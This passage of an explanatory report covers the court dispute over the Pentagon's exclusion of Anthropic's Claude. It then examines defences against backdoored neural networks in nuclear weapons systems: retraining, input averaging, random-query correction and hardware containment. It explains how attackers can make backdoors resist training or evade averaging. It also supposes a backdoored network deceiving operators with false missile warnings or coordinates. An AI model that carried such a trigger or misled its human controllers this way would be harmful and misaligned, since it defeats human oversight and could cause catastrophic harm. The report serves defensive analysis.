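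On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to press reports, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, didn't think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

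Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws, and the appeals judges said they did not disagree with the California decision. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other agencies may still use it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which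 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

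## Making hidden behaviour harmless without finding it

The Pentagon dealt with the risk of a poisoned model by excluding the company that trained it. A buyer can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one, by changing the network or its inputs so that the trigger stops working, or by keeping the network away from anything that could send a Critical Signal. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor for standard image networks, claims that no efficient test can detect it, and recommends more work on defences that don't depend on detection.

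### Training the backdoor away

The simplest method is further training on clean data. This gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, but an attacker can prepare for it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a yes-or-no network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under ordinary training. The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final unit that takes their majority vote. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Moving one weight can affect only one copy, so the majority vote and the error stay the same, and training leaves every weight unchanged.

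A reviewer would soon notice a network that learned nothing from new examples, and could reject it for that reason. The signature backdoor is harder to spot because only the part that checks signatures resists training, while the rest of the network can still learn normally. On ordinary inputs, the signature check always outputs "no", and slightly changing its weights would not change that answer.

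### Averaging over nearby inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues also proposed a defence that works while the network is in use. A small program makes many copies of each input with slight random changes, runs the network on all of them and averages the answers.

Suppose a network takes a position along a flight path and classifies the ground below as river or land. A backdoor reverses the answer whenever the position, in millimetres, ends in 377. The defender's program runs the network on several hundred positions, each shifted from the original by a random distance of up to 50 metres in either direction, and takes the majority answer. Only about one in 1,000 of the shifted positions ends in 377, so the backdoor has almost no effect.

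The averaging loses detail. In the middle of a river 40 metres wide, only 40 percent of the moved positions are over water, so the majority answer is "land". Shorter moves would keep the river on the map but protect only against smaller changes. The proof covers doctored inputs that differ from the original by much less than the averaging distance. It holds no matter how maliciously someone built the network, and testers can measure the loss of accuracy directly. An attacker who can make larger changes without anyone noticing can still get past the defence, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of the signature backdoor that does so.

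Averaging also can't correct an answer that is wrong throughout a neighbourhood. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that an attacker who cares about one input can corrupt everything around it. In the river example, the attacker could make the network label a 200-metre stretch of land as river. Near the middle of that stretch, every moved position would give the same wrong answer. On a path 1,000 kilometres long, this adds errors on only 0.02 percent of positions, which an accuracy test would probably miss.

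*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the backdoor hidden in random weights, but its tests did not include averaging. In that network, adding the attacker's key to any input reverses the sign of its score. The same happens to every randomly changed copy of the input, and therefore to the average score. The averages with and without the key can be close together only if both are near zero, so averaging widely enough to neutralize the key would leave the network with no clear answer even on unaltered inputs.

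### Asking about random inputs instead

The 2024 paper takes a different approach, which it compares to washing your hands. Washing removes germs without anyone having to see them, and does no harm if there are none. The defender works out the answer to an input from the network's responses to random inputs, instead of relying on its response to the original input, which an attacker may have chosen.

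The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, and someone has rigged it to get 17 + 25 wrong. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which gives 77, and then 25 − 60, which wraps around to 65. Finally, 77 + 65 gives 42, the right answer, without the user ever asking for 17 + 25. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

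This works well against scattered errors, but it would fail if the saboteur had rigged every pair that adds up to 42, because the last question always uses such a pair. A defence against malicious networks therefore needs more carefully chosen questions.

Goldwasser and colleagues do this for tasks where the right answer is close to *linear*, meaning that moving a given distance in a given direction always changes it by the same amount. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the suspect input, chosen so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed range. The attacker can't corrupt many inputs without spoiling the network's accuracy, so the network's answers at both points are probably good. The defender uses these two answers to calculate what the answer at the suspect input would be if the task were exactly linear, repeats this with new points,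 and takes the median of the results.

In this invented example, the right answer is 3 at the suspect input and rises by 2 over the distance to the edge of the allowed range:

| Position of the two points (0 = suspect input, 1 = edge) | Network's answers | Estimate at the suspect input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.90 | 4.40 and 4.80, both exact | 3.00 |
| 0.70 and 0.90 | 4.39 and 4.81, each off by 0.01 | 2.92 |
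| 0.98 and 0.99 | 4.95 and 4.99, each off by 0.01 | 1.03 |

The last row is typical of networks whose inputs have many dimensions. If the allowed range is a ball in 100 dimensions, nearly all of its volume is close to the surface, and a random point has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being less than halfway from the centre to the surface. The two points are therefore usually close together and far from the suspect input, which magnifies small errors. To guarantee a given accuracy on every input, the basic method needs a network whose error on most inputs is smaller by a factor of 20 times the number of dimensions, or 2,000 for 100 dimensions. A refined version magnifies errors less and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, provided the noise in the true answers isn't malicious. Another version handles curves described by polynomials, but its errors can grow far more.

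The basic method needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't increase with the number of inputs. Training a new linear model would take at least roughly as many examples as there are inputs.

The strongest guarantee is for networks whose inputs are all yes-or-no values. Writing yes as 1 and no as −1, any function of such inputs is a sum of products of inputs, each with a fixed coefficient. For example, this one gives 1 if a and b are both yes, and −1 otherwise:

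> −½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab

The method works if the right answers are close to a function whose coefficients are all either zero or fairly large, such as one that depends on only a few input variables or a decision tree with few levels. A backdoor that affects very few inputs barely changes the coefficients, so a known search algorithm finds the same important products whether or not the network has one. The defender then discards the network and estimates the coefficients from honest examples. Knowing which products matter saves a lot of work, because 1,000 input variables have nearly 500,000 possible pairs, even before counting larger products. The resulting model is almost statistically indistinguishable from one that a defender could have built without the suspect network.

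The defender doesn't have to trust the network for any of this, and can check its overall accuracy with a few fresh examples, but must know that the right answers have the required form. The main results also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range, which isn't true of real camera images. The yes-or-no method also fails if the attacker has poisoned the examples used to estimate the coefficients.

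These conditions limit how useful the methods are for weapons. If engineers know that a task is nearly linear, they can usually write the formula in C, where reviewers can read it. Engineers want networks for tasks such as recognizing landmarks, for which nobody knows a formula. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real systems. The Air Force's ban on random execution would also keep these methods out of any software that cancels Critical Signals or sends Safing Commands.

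### Walling the network off

Containment doesn't require reviewers to know anything about the backdoor. The Department of the Air Force has containment rules in an attachment to the 2022 text on *continuous delivery*, the practice of releasing small software updates frequently. The attachment forbids continuous delivery for nuclear critical software, because updates would bypass independent review, but allows it for other software that cannot affect the critical software. The same conditions would suit a large network that its vendor replaces several times a year.

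The outside software must not share memory with the critical software. Designers can put the two on separate single-core processors, or use an operating system that strictly confines each program to its own part of memory. Separate cores on one chip are not enough, because they generally share some memory.

The critical software also must not process any data or commands from outside. It can send out status information, such as whether the weapon is safe, but only over a one-way connection. It must send this automatically rather than on request, because a request is an input and could exploit a flaw in the software that reads it.

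If a Critical Signal has to travel through outside equipment, the weapon system must encrypt it, and the outside software must not have the key. Encryption, combined with a check that the message is genuine, stops the outside software from altering a signal without detection. The software can still discard a signal, which matters most for a Safing Command.

To help with this, the Air Force suggests placing a small processor or logic chip between the main processor and the function that prearms the weapon. The device monitors regular "keep alive" messages and withdraws consent if they stop for a set time. Reviewers can check this single-purpose device far more easily than an operating system.

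The manual presents this device as protection against software that fails, but a malicious program could keep sending the messages after the crew had withdrawn consent. Only the critical software should be able to send them, and it should stop when the crew withdraws consent. If it also encrypts and numbers each message, outside software can't forge one or usefully repeat an old one. Outside software could still block the messages, but that would only make the weapon safe.

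The final irreversible signal also needs two distinct human affirmations, such as prearming followed by release. A code entered before the mission begins doesn't count as one of them. Withdrawing consent takes only one action. For ground-launched missiles, the Department of the Air Force (2023) required designs that prevent any one operator from transmitting the authorization and launch command.

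### What a backdoor behind the wall cannot do

Suppose a bomber has a large network on its own processor that summarizes weather reports and draws maps. A saboteur has planted a backdoor in it, and sends a weather report containing the trigger. The network's output is now whatever the saboteur wants, but the weapon stays under the crew's control:

| Attack | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Change the record of the crew's consent | The network can't reach the critical software's memory |
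| Send a false Prearm message | The critical software accepts no messages from the network |
| Send a command back along the status line | The line carries data in only one direction |
| Alter an encrypted signal passing through | The receiver rejects it, because the network doesn't have the key |
| Block a Safing Command passing through | The keep-alive messages stop, and the small device withdraws consent |

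None of these defences depends on what the network contains, so they don't require anyone to detect the backdoor. Reviewers have to check the wall between the two sides, which consists of ordinary code and wiring. The Verification Organization must confirm that the design and the release process protect the critical software. Automated tests must run on every release and concentrate on any hardware that the two sides share, such as network controllers.

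The wall works only if the weapon doesn't need the network's answers. A network that recognizes landmarks to confirm the target's location has to send its answer to the critical software, so it can't be kept outside the wall. Checking that the answer is in a valid format wouldn't help, because a false position can have a valid format too.

Designers could reduce the danger by requiring other instruments to confirm the location first and allowing such a network only to block arming. A backdoor could then make the network fail to block arming when it should, which would leave the weapon no less safe than without the network, or make it block a legitimate mission.

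### Misleading the people

Sabotage that vetoes a legitimate mission or blocks a valid launch order is generally a reliability problem under the Air Force's definitions. The safeguards can make this kind of sabotage easier, because a backdoored network that can interrupt the keep-alive messages can put the weapon in a safe state whenever the saboteur chooses. Designers can reduce this risk by routing the messages away from the network, but the nuclear safety rules don't require them to.

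The network could also deceive the people who control the weapon, which is more dangerous. The rules trace every Critical Signal back to the action of an authorized person, but they do not cover that person's reasons for acting. Suppose a backdoored network sorts satellite data for a missile warning centre, and the trigger makes it report 200 incoming missiles. If the president believes the report and orders a response, the crews will receive a genuine order, enter valid codes and give both affirmations. The weapons will then launch even though every part of the wall has worked.

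Sabotage would be harder to notice in aircraft mission planning software, which is exempt from nuclear safety certification. If a network supplies false coordinates and the operator copies them, the weapon system will treat them as the operator's choice. On aircraft with several crew members, only one at a time may enter targeting data. A second person can check the entry, but the check achieves little if both rely on the same display.

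The wall still gives some protection against deceptive displays. Aircraft must have a dedicated area of the screen for the weapon's status, and only a person can dismiss a warning about it. If the critical software draws that area, a compromised map can't make a prearmed weapon look safe.

For warnings of attack, the best protection is evidence that hasn't passed through the network. In November 1979, data simulating a Soviet missile attack appeared on live displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. If one network had processed the data from all those sensors, the officers might have received the same false answer from each.

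### Law and policy on human control

US law addresses AI in nuclear command mainly through section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, enacted in December 2024. Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* summarizes it as a policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from commanders. Carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons must still require positive human actions. President Biden and China's leadership shared this position, according to Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024). Under the section, AI also should not make strategic weapons easier to compromise, but this is a statement of policy and does not specify a test for backdoors.

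The policy still allows AI to contribute to the information that leads to a decision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop the section, explains that the military may use AI in early warning and strategic communications. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. Even that promise would not help much if the human saw only what the network displayed.

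The fiscal 2026 act added more general provisions. LawAI, a research group, highlights a framework for assessing AI models, security requirements for buying AI systems and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. The first two could give officials a reason to look for backdoors.

A Senate bill, S. 4113, would turn part of the principle into a prohibition. According to Congress Docket's June 2026 summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. The bill would also restrict the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Its nuclear provision would not cover a warning network whose output led people to launch, because people would still execute the launch.
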